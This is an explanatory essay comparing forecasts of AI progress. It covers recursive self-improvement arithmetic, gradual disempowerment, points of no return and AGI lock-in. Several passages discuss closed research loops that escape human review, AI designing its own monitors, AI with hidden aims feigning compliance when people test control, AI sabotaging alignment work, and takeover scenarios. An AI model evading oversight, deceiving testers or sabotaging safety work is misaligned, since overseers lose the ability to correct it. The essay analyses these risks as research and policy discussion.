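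Narayanan and Kapoor are uncertain which view of AI is correct, and governments can't tell either, so the essay recommends policies that would help in both cases, starting with better evidence about how people use AI and what goes wrong. Its general approach to catastrophe is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for advertising or fraud, so much of the defence has to come from other safeguards, such as spam filters and bank checks.

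*AI as Normal Technology* opposes nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands. If AI is normal, this would concentrate wealth and power without good reason, and if one of the few systems failed, everybody who relied on it would suffer. The paper's argument favours steps that governments can reverse. A reporting rule that proves pointless can be repealed in a year, while breaking up a monopoly that the state created may take decades. But this preference assumes that governments could still change course after waiting, which *AI 2027* denies.

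### What the two camps agreed on

In November 2025 both sides published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen writing for AI 2027 and Narayanan and Kapoor for AI as Normal Technology. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen said they too expect continuous progress, but with rapid acceleration around the time AI automates AI research. They consider superintelligence and Dyson swarms (vast fleets of solar collectors around the Sun) possible within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year economic growth.

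They agreed on more than this contrast suggests:

- AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", which might not happen this decade.
- Strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology.
- AI will be at least as important as the internet, though it may go on failing at some everyday tasks even after it has mastered most existing tests.
- Nobody has solved alignment, and AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
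- Companies should be open about their systems, and governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

The second point is a considerable concession from Narayanan and Kapoor. It changes "AI is a normal technology" from a claim about AI in general to a forecast about the coming years, which strong AGI could overturn. The AI 2027 team conceded in turn that the ordinary rules of adoption apply until strong AGI arrives. The remaining dispute is largely about whether AI can speed up AI research enough to produce strong AGI before society has adapted to the AI it already has.

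### When AI research would speed itself up

In a simple model, this depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work a developer gets from a fixed stock of computers, so if it doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research. Cumulative research effort is all the research done so far.

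One doubling of efficiency then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is 0.5, for example, the total must quadruple each time, from 1 to 4 to 16 to 64. The new effort in each step is 3, then 12, then 48, so it also quadruples. In general, every doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI researchers also work twice as productively after each doubling. Dividing the extra work by the extra productivity gives

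time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Each doubling takes less time than the last when r is above 1 and more time when r is below 1. The same is true of the equation from Google DeepMind's safety plan, which reduces to this model if its λ equals 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time to a thousandfold gain |
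| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 1,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 | 25 years |
| 1 | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

With r = 2, infinitely many doublings, including the first, would take 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, so growth must hit some limit before then.

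The model has a threshold at r = 1, but crossing it has a limited effect at first. After three years, efficiency would have grown about sixfold with r = 0.8 and about elevenfold with r = 1.2. An observer with ordinary, noisy data might not be able to tell whether r was above or below 1. If r stays constant, the difference becomes enormous later.

That is one of several strong assumptions. In the model, as in Google DeepMind's equation, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, with no wait for experiments. It is also assumed that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done, and that every improvement is available to them immediately.

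Relaxing these assumptions can change the result. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers produces only 1.32 times as much research, because they duplicate one another's work. Even with r = 2, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 7 percent longer than the last, so progress would slow down instead of exploding. Growth in the stock of computers has the opposite effect, and could keep progress fast even if r were well below 1.

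Delays also limit growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research organisation Forethought, shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time for one trip around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. If developers need at least a month to train and check each new system, and efficiency doubles once per system, the doubling times in the last row of the table stop shrinking at the ninth doubling. Efficiency would still grow about 4,000-fold a year from then on. The analysis also describes a neglected middle case, in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Doubling times of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on, would produce this pattern, because their sum has no upper limit.

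Experiments are another constraint. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models AI's effect on any research field using the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Suppose a project's tasks must be done in sequence, and AI speeds up the tasks that used to take 80 percent of the time by a factor of 100. The project now takes 20.8 percent as long, so research moves 4.8 times as fast. If AI sped up those tasks by a factor of a million, research would still move only about 5 times as fast.

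### Evidence that progress is getting harder

No laboratory in which AI does all the research is known to exist, so researchers have to infer r for such a laboratory from historical evidence. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from such evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns and significantly accelerate progress.

The technology writer Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion in September 2026, estimating in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He compared a model of the loop with public measures of progress, including scores on a broad index of tests, METR's time horizons and OpenAI's figures on its own research. According to a summary by the economics blogger Noah Smith, Naam read OpenAI's data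 as showing that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. Naam also argued that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more computing power and money, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating.

If the strength of the loop means roughly the same thing as r in the simple model, Naam's estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2. On a fixed stock of computers, the second doubling would then take at least 16 times as long as the first. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, which fits his estimate if most of the improvement comes from building more computers and spending more money. He stressed that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

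In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, a follow-up on large teams of AI agents, Naam (2026) distinguished speed from intelligence. More agents can solve many problems sooner, but on harder problems the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. *Lossy self-improvement*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes a similar friction, with repetition and waste growing as a developer adds agents and computers. Both describe the kind of duplication that turned the r = 2 explosion into a slowdown. Naam acknowledged that there is less experimental evidence on this than he would like, and most of it concerns existing models.

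METR's November estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic contradicts his earlier claim that nothing was accelerating. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives two reasons for caution besides the redactions: Anthropic commissioned the report, and the company was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are good reasons to want a second measurement, but they don't reveal an error in the first.

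The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has sped up but doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes their November analysis, which compared AI progress with research spending and found that each unit of progress cost more than the last. They then estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

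Rising costs alone don't show which side of the threshold AI development is on, because in the simple model each doubling of efficiency can take more research than the last on either side. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, but progress still explodes because productivity has doubled. With r = 0.5, each takes four times as much, and progress slows. Progress slows only if the research needed more than doubles each time. A chart of spending per unit of progress can't show whether it does until somebody converts dollars into research effort and test scores into efficiency, so Garicano and Imas's estimated model is stronger evidence than rising costs.

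### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the other direction. In his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, which Smith quotes, he recalled that a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He thinks AI research will go the same way. Wherever developers could check models' answers and give them thousands of rounds of practice, the models have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Patel argues that developers can check much of AI research this way, and that it benefits from the same persistence and knack for connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Once AI matches the best human researchers, he expects algorithms to improve radically faster, partly because today's systems already work at about ten times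 human speed.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel defends his forecast of superintelligence by 2030. He also says he has spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. He calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar jobs. He is therefore close to Narayanan and Kapoor on how useful AI is now, but he thinks AI research is unusually easy to automate.

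His comparison is strongest for research with quick, inexpensive tests, such as making code run faster. It is weaker for the largest questions. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, but finding out whether a new training method works at full scale may take months and a large share of a company's computers, so an AI can't practice that thousands of times. Small experiments can stand in for large ones, but an important unknown is how often their results fail to hold at full scale.

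Patel also describes AI as gathering a great deal of low-hanging fruit. This would produce a burst of progress, but the easy discoveries would run out, so r could be high at first and then fall. The record in mathematics shows that AI can go from useless to superhuman at finding answers, but it provides less evidence about how long such a burst lasts when each answer has to make the next one easier to find.

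### From faster research to a changed world

Even a very high r concerns only software. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each claim combines a direction with a speed and scale, so someone can accept the direction of all three and still reject the speed of any one.

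Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by the pace of physical technology, which separates the last claim from the others. She assumes that AI research succeeds and measures only how many years' worth of progress a field such as batteries would then make in a single year.

Jones's bottlenecks show why the answers vary so much. Suppose half the time needed to develop a better battery is spent thinking, and half is spent making cells and charging them repeatedly to see how they wear out. Instant thinking would then give two years of progress in one. To get ten years in one, AI would also have to cut the physical half by four fifths, using robots, simulations, or better-chosen experiments run in parallel. AI 2027 predicts that superintelligence will find ways like these around the delays. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delays to remain, and they would add the years that carmakers and regulators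 need before the new battery is used in cars.

Two people who agree that r is 2 can therefore disagree completely about the following decade. Even if both expect the physical world to change slowly, they can disagree about how dangerous AI is, because an AI doesn't need advances in physical technology, such as better batteries, to break into a computer network.

Smith doubts that the intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. In his introduction to Naam's September post, he wrote that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them. He thinks the AI of 2040 will look godlike "whether or not it explodes into an actual god in 2027". This fits the model in one way, since growth in computing power could bring very capable AI even if r never reached 1. But the 13 years between those dates matter to a society trying to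 prepare, because the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend takes years to build and would help far more in 2040 than in 2027.

### Is a closed research loop a threshold?

People on most sides of this debate worry about the point when AI systems conduct AI research without human involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor signed the warning about a secret intelligence explosion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments in September 2026 to act because automated AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

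Anyone who accepts this danger accepts a kind of threshold, but it differs from the one Narayanan and Kapoor deny, which is a level of capability that would suddenly transform the world. A research loop closes when people stop reviewing the work. The systems may be no more capable afterward than before, and hospitals and factories would see no immediate change. Managers could also close the loop gradually, by approving more and more results without reading them, so that nobody could say exactly when it closed.

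The concession still matters because the argument in "AI as Normal Technology" relies on people keeping power over capable systems. In a closed loop, the systems that people are supposed to limit would design their own successors and many of the tools for monitoring them. External safeguards such as audits and restricted access would have to work with little help from anyone who understood the research.

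For a while, the company could still reopen the loop by putting people back in charge of reviewing the work. How long it would have depends on r and on how quickly its staff lose track of the work. If somebody noticed a serious problem after the third doubling of efficiency, on the schedule in the table, the company would have eight years to investigate before the next doubling was complete with r = 0.5, but only about four months with r = 2.

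## Gradual disempowerment: a permanent loss without a decisive event

Societies might lose control of their future without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a contest for power, just as a company could close its research loop without anyone noticing the day it happened.

Gradual disempowerment fits badly with a well-known definition of existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", and that a true existential catastrophe must be "the point where we failed". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes him to represent the conventional view. She adds that Ord contrasted the sudden danger of nuclear weapons with the slow process of climate change, but that nobody had drawn the same contrast for existential risks from AI.

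*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* asks whether an existential catastrophe has to be a specific event, or even look catastrophic. If it does, a slow loss of humanity's potential doesn't count, however bad and permanent it is. A slow loss counts as much as a sudden one only if permanence is all that matters. Ord's wording leaves some room for a slow loss, because people might pass "the point where we failed" without anyone remembering when.

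### How small harms could end in collapse

In the conventional picture, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, one superintelligent system starts the catastrophe and quickly reaches almost every part of society, and nothing is strong enough to stop it. In what she calls accumulative risk, many AI systems each do limited harm. These harms spread between connected parts of society and worsen one another, until a modest shock that society would have survived earlier causes a collapse.

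She bases this on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads to connected parts, grows as they react, and may push the whole system past a threshold. For example, a small trading error can set off a chain of automated trades.

A simplified power grid shows how slow weakening can produce a sudden failure. Ten power stations can each carry 100 units of load, and if one fails, the other nine share its load equally. If each station normally carries 89 units, the remaining nine must then carry about 98.9 each, and the grid survives. If each normally carries 91, they must carry about 101.1 each, so they all fail. Two extra units per station are enough for one failure to cause a total blackout, even though all ten stations were working normally until then.

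Kasirzadeh illustrates her argument with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

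Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI manipulation had already destabilized. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Previously minor errors in AI systems now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

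The scenario explains well why distrust makes a blackout more dangerous, but an attack on three continents is not a modest shock. It would badly damage a healthy society too, so the scenario doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier harms.

It is also doubtful that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Baum and colleagues thought rebuilding was possible after many catastrophes. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one, but she leaves it to later work to simulate the process and estimate its probability.

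### Losing influence while the economy grows

A society could also lose control without collapsing. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) begin *Position*, a conference paper on gradual disempowerment, by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people at all. Their answer is partly that people deliberately shape these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly that the systems have always needed people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas survive only if people pass them on. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

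AI could remove institutions' dependence on people through a series of sensible decisions. A company replaces its accountants with software that is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes, then later replaces the managers who supervised them. Each step may benefit the company's customers. But as machines take over more of the work, the company has less reason to care what people want.

The same applies to governments. In a hypothetical state where workers provide 80 percent of revenue, a strike that halves their work costs the state 40 percent of its revenue. If workers provide 5 percent and taxes on AI profits supply most of the rest, the same strike costs it 2.5 percent. Citizens may still have the right to strike and vote, but the government would lose much less by ignoring them.

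Culture has depended on human survival too. An ideology that led its followers to stop working or feeding themselves would die out with them. If machines did the work and spread the ideology, it could last much longer.

Losses in one area then make losses in the others harder to correct. People without wages have less money for political campaigns. A state that no longer needs their work can resist their demands. AI also gives the state far more influence over what they believe, which makes it harder for them to organize. As a result, they are less able to change the economic rules that cost them their wages.

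*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds loss of skill as a cause. Institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck rely on it less. People who no longer make decisions lose the ability to make them, and with it the ability to challenge the systems that replaced them.

Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent because strikes, boycotts, elections and protests all rely on influence that people would already have lost. They expect the disempowerment to be global, and warn that people may eventually be unable to obtain the resources they need to flourish. They also argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough, because the designers would still be competing. In their view, nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this outcome.

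Kasirzadeh's scenario still ends in a triggering event and a collapse, but theirs needs neither.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems that each do limited harm | Many useful AI systems that replace people |
| Triggering event | The system's own actions | A shock to a weakened society | None |
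| What people notice | A sudden disaster | Years of trouble, then a collapse | Possibly a booming economy |
| Obstacle to recovery | The AI prevents it, or nobody survives | Essential systems fail together | People lack the means to bring it about |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) merges the last two columns. It describes gradual loss of control as disruptions that build up until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, and illustrates this with a scenario of gradual disempowerment in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford to live. A forecaster using this definition might wait for a trigger that never comes.

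### Jedlička on resistance and conflict

Both accounts assume that people do little to defend themselves. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that a smooth decline is therefore unlikely. In his reading, all the feedback in both papers reinforces the danger.

He thinks they leave out, among other things, how people interpret events. People respond to what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, if a company lays off workers because of bad business decisions but the public blames AI, the anger will turn on AI.

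Beliefs can then lead to organized action. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, campaigners have held hunger strikes against AI development, and American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička observes that AI now threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier displaced workers. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and people who have lost work or independence because of it.

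Resistance could also start at home. Jedlička describes an experiment in which children formed strong bonds with mute robots within days. Some people who grow up with such machines may defend them in politics. Others may rebel against a machine they feel is limiting their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

He also doubts that the decline would be global. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, China's government controls both the technology and public debate about it, and the United States regulates lightly. Because of such differences, societies would probably change in different ways and at different speeds.

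Jedlička overstates his case when he says that the two papers leave out all restraining feedback. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and in a footnote she asks how to recognize when restraining feedback can no longer contain the damage. Jedlička also notes that Kulveit and colleagues consider revolution but assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent it. The disagreement is therefore more about how well resistance would work than about whether anyone would resist.

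Jedlička's historical examples are good evidence that people would fight back, but much weaker evidence that they would win, especially if they waited until machines had replaced most of them. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Machine-breaking didn't depend on the value of labour in the same way, but Jedlička acknowledges that its direct effects were often short-lived.

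Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity. If enough people believe that superintelligence is coming, they may force governments to restrict AI before it arrives, and their belief would keep the prediction from coming true. Hinton, Bengio and other scientists took a small step in this direction in September 2026, when they appealed to governments in response to an intelligence explosion that hadn't happened.

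Smooth progress in AI could therefore produce a sudden break in politics. Jedlička doesn't assume that the break would help. A government might crush the opposition and become harder to challenge for decades, or people might ignore the warnings. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out. This delay matters because people might lose their bargaining power in the meantime.

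### Would people notice and correct the drift?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post its author calls very rough, makes the most detailed case for optimism. It argues that gradual disempowerment would be visible while people still had time to study it, and that they could use powerful AI to help them respond. By the time an AI takeover or a human coup is obvious, by contrast, it may be too late to respond, and whoever is behind it will be fighting to succeed. If everyone stood to lose from gradual disempowerment, they would also all have a strong reason to act.

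The post then challenges the economic argument. People might stop earning wages, but the human owners of companies and property would still receive income from them. Even if AI systems earned wages, people could make more systems so easily that competition might push those wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

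Even if AI produced most culture, people would still influence it by choosing what to pay for. Those who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were doing well. Human control of politics might be easier still to preserve, because a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI advisers were truthful, these leaders would know that they were about to lose power, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement.

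The post therefore predicts that power will become concentrated in a few people. It guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than everyone being disempowered even though AI systems do what their developers intend.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but most of them still could. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number from 0 to 1, and point out that this number doesn't measure how influence is distributed among people. A society in which thirty people decide everything might score the same as one in which millions each have a little influence. The thirty might also deliberately make their power permanent.

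One of the paper's co-authors responded to a related argument in a comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*. Giving everyone a fully aligned AI representative, the co-author wrote, wouldn't necessarily solve important collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

Two imaginary companies of equal size show why good advice might not be enough. The first lets AI make all its decisions and grows by 20 percent a year. The second keeps people in charge of important decisions and grows by 15 percent. After 20 years the first company is about 2.3 times as large as the second, and after 50 years about 8.4 times. The second company's share of their combined business falls from 50 percent to 30 and then to 11. Its AI adviser can explain this truthfully but can't make the first company slow down.

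A law requiring human control at both companies would solve the problem. But countries compete too, and no government can impose such a law on all of them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that a small number of leaders could reach a deal, while *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that competition will be harder to contain. This seems to be their main disagreement.

They also disagree about whether AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. If developers had millions of AI systems work on improving alignment at more than a hundred times human speed, those systems might fix the remaining problems within a few years. They might instead sabotage the work, but that would be an ordinary AI takeover. The post allows for a third possibility, in which the systems neither help nor sabotage, but suggests it may be unstable.

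The post also describes a version of the scenario that its author found more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies operate in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their products. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. These customers come to believe that AI systems are entitled to pursue their own projects, and they stop caring what happens in 20 years. Some people still want truthful AI, but they use AI more cautiously, start fewer companies, and control a shrinking share of the economy.

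Here the drift is visible and some people describe it accurately, but too few others want to listen. The optimistic case therefore depends on people wanting the truth as well as having access to it.

### How could a forecaster detect a point of no return?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, wrote in November that humanity is unlikely to hand over control in a single decision, and that people will probably gradually lose the ability to change course. He still finds the idea of a point of no return useful. He lists it separately from the date when AI has clearly taken charge and the date when everyone is dead, so it could come well before either. He thought it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity would pass this point in 2027.

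A steady decline can pass such a point on a day when nothing unusual happens. In a hypothetical country, AI runs the electricity network and 1,000 engineers still know how to run it without AI. Each year 10 percent of those remaining retire and nobody replaces them. If the country needs at least 100 of them to train a new generation, it loses the ability to do so after about 22 years. The network still works as well as before then, and 99 engineers can do nearly as much as 100.

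A forecaster could count the engineers but might not know how many the country needs. If it needs 200, there would be too few after about 15 years, and if it needs 50, after about 28. Even then, the loss may not be permanent, since foreign engineers or an AI tutor might be able to teach the subject. The forecaster would have to rule out every such alternative to establish a point of no return.

The proposed indicators are still at an early stage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes three research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues: distinguish AI that strengthens people from AI that displaces their influence, find the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically weakened, and measure which remedies work. It warns that people may give up authority in military systems before anyone detects the decline. It suggests that once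 researchers define disempowerment more clearly, they could follow the same systems for years and look for trends.

Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She calls for warning thresholds but doesn't specify any, and they could be as hard to determine as the number of engineers the imaginary country needs.

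*The enrichment paradox* (2026) makes claims that are easier to test. In its mathematical model, people's own abilities decline sharply once AI performance passes a critical level, even if AI improves gradually. The model predicts that researchers will find this sharp drop, and that people's abilities won't recover the same way they declined if the AI is removed. The paper describes the critical level as a hypothesis that long-term studies still need to test.

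In this model, perfectly reliable AI makes people most vulnerable in the long run, because they never have to practise working without it. The paper compares such people to *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside insects and has lost about 87 percent of its ancestral genes over at least 200 million years of dependence. The paper's proposed remedy is regular "fire drills", in which people work without AI.

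Such drills could also provide a warning. A hospital might switch off its diagnostic system for a week each year and record how long its doctors take to regain their former accuracy. If they needed two days in the first year, five in the third and three weeks in the sixth, the hospital would know it was becoming more dependent on the system, even if its patients were receiving better care than ever. It would have time to retrain its staff, just as rising neutron counts gave Fermi's team time to stop before the reactor went out of control.

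Drills measure skill, but a society also needs the authority to use that skill. Doctors may be able to work without AI while insurers, managers and regulators all insist that they use it. To test authority, people would have to reverse a real decision, for example by ending an AI contract that a government agency relies on and giving the work back to the agency's staff.

If people try to take an important decision back from an AI system and succeed, they show that a return was still possible in that area on that date. Even this could mislead, since an AI system with hidden aims might give way on matters that don't affect its plans. A failed attempt doesn't prove that a return is impossible, because people may have chosen a bad moment or a weak method. Forecasters will therefore find it much easier to show that a society has not yet passed a point of no return than that it has. They can at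 least record when people last took an important decision back against opposition, how long it took, and what they gave up to do it.

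## AGI and lock-in: could an outcome be made permanent?

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it, but people could also try to make an outcome permanent. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the fullest case that they could succeed. It argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

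This claim is about what people could do. Finnveden and colleagues say little about whether anyone would do it, and they acknowledge that perhaps almost nobody would want an institution that its founders couldn't alter if they changed their minds.

Finnveden and colleagues count a feature of the world as locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has fallen sharply. Ord had defined lock-in by whether key features of a civilization are "almost impossible to change". They avoid that wording because how hard something is to change depends on who is trying. For example, if a regime designed its citizens to love it, they might be able to overthrow it at any time but never want to.

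### Why past regimes ended

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues trace such failures to a few causes:

- Outsiders. The Spanish and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century.
- Death. A new leader may want something different from the old one, and each generation brings new opinions.
- New technology. Farming favoured more hierarchical societies, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread.
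- Rebellion. Soldiers or police launch a coup, or stand aside while others do.

They treat natural disasters separately, as a threat that any very old institution would have to survive.

Removing one cause of a regime's end does little to prolong it while the others remain. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, in which the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. Suppose five independent causes would each end a regime once in 500 years on average, so that the regime lasts about 100 years. Removing one cause would extend that to 125 years, and removing four would extend it to 500. The regime becomes permanent only if all five disappear, so the case for lock-in has to address all of them.

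### Keeping a text intact

To last, an institution must first preserve a record of its purpose. Digital storage makes this much easier, because computers can compare copies and repair the damaged ones.

Suppose three computers each hold one sentence of a constitution, and each has a 1 percent chance of garbling its copy in a given year. Once a year they compare copies, and the majority version replaces any that differs. The sentence is lost only if at least two copies go wrong in the same year, which has a probability of

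3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03 percent. Five copies would reduce this to about 0.001 percent.

Comparing the copies every year gives the sentence a 97 percent chance of surviving a century. If nobody compared the three copies until the century was over, each would have a 37 percent chance of being intact, but the chance that at least two were intact would be only 30 percent, so keeping three copies would be worse than keeping one.

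The copies must also fail independently. If a software fault garbles all three in one year out of a thousand, the failure rate rises to about 0.13 percent, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 0.1 percent.

In the comments on the forum version of *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden calculated what it would take to preserve a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years. He used an error rate for ordinary computer memory and assumed the computer resets each bit to the majority value every day.

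| Copies of each bit | After a billion years |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Each bit has a 0.4 percent chance of having stayed intact |
| 3 | About two million of the petabyte's bits are wrong |
| 5 | There is a 99.99 percent chance that every bit is right |

To guard against earthquakes and careless staff, he added five separate sites, bringing the total to 25 times the original storage. Another commenter, Trammell, noted that a civilization spending 96 percent of its storage on backups might lose to one that didn't. Finnveden answered that the civilization would need this much backup only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

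All of this assumes that somebody keeps supplying electricity and new hardware for a billion years. It also protects only the text.

### Keeping its meaning

Suppose a constitution gives every adult citizen one vote. Centuries later, citizens are digital and can copy themselves, and a candidate makes a million copies of herself the week before an election. Every computer still stores the rule's exact wording, but that wording doesn't settle whether the copies can vote.

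Finnveden and colleagues propose that an institution with AGI could store minds as well as texts. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma they never imagined, but such an institution could keep an AI that had discussed thousands of hard cases with its founders, restart it from its original state whenever a new question arose, and ask it for a ruling. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

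The revived judge would know nothing about the intervening centuries, so whoever briefed it could influence the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest starting many copies, giving each the evidence in a different order, and letting them discuss the result. If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could choose a safe second-best option and steer its AIs away from the question in future.

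Wei Dai, a cryptographer who commented on the forum version, described a failure that voting among copies of an AI wouldn't catch. Suppose a civilization has permanently committed itself to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a convincing but wrong argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilization's AIs share, so even a thousand copies would all vote for the design. They adopt it and produce something else entirely, while believing that they have kept their original goal.

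Finnveden broadly agreed. He thought that an open-minded civilization with plenty of time would probably find such errors, but he was less hopeful about one that was attached to its current views. Its rulers could give most AIs narrow jobs and forbid all of them to do anything resembling philosophy, which he said "seems like a bad idea". Wei Dai doubted that rulers could separate philosophy from technology neatly, since using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He also thought that how much value lock-in would sacrifice mattered more than whether it was feasible, since few founders would want a method that preserved their goal by giving up 99 percent of what the future could have been worth, even if it was feasible.

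Preserving a goal can conflict with pursuing it well. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that lock-in could last in a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years and gives up growth and new technology, because it would seldom face questions its founders hadn't considered.

### Officials who never change sides

Coups work because rulers depend on people who can desert them. A regime run by loyal AI systems wouldn't have this weakness. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that such a regime could store a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Copies that have learned less could supervise AIs that have learned a lot on the job and might have changed as a result.

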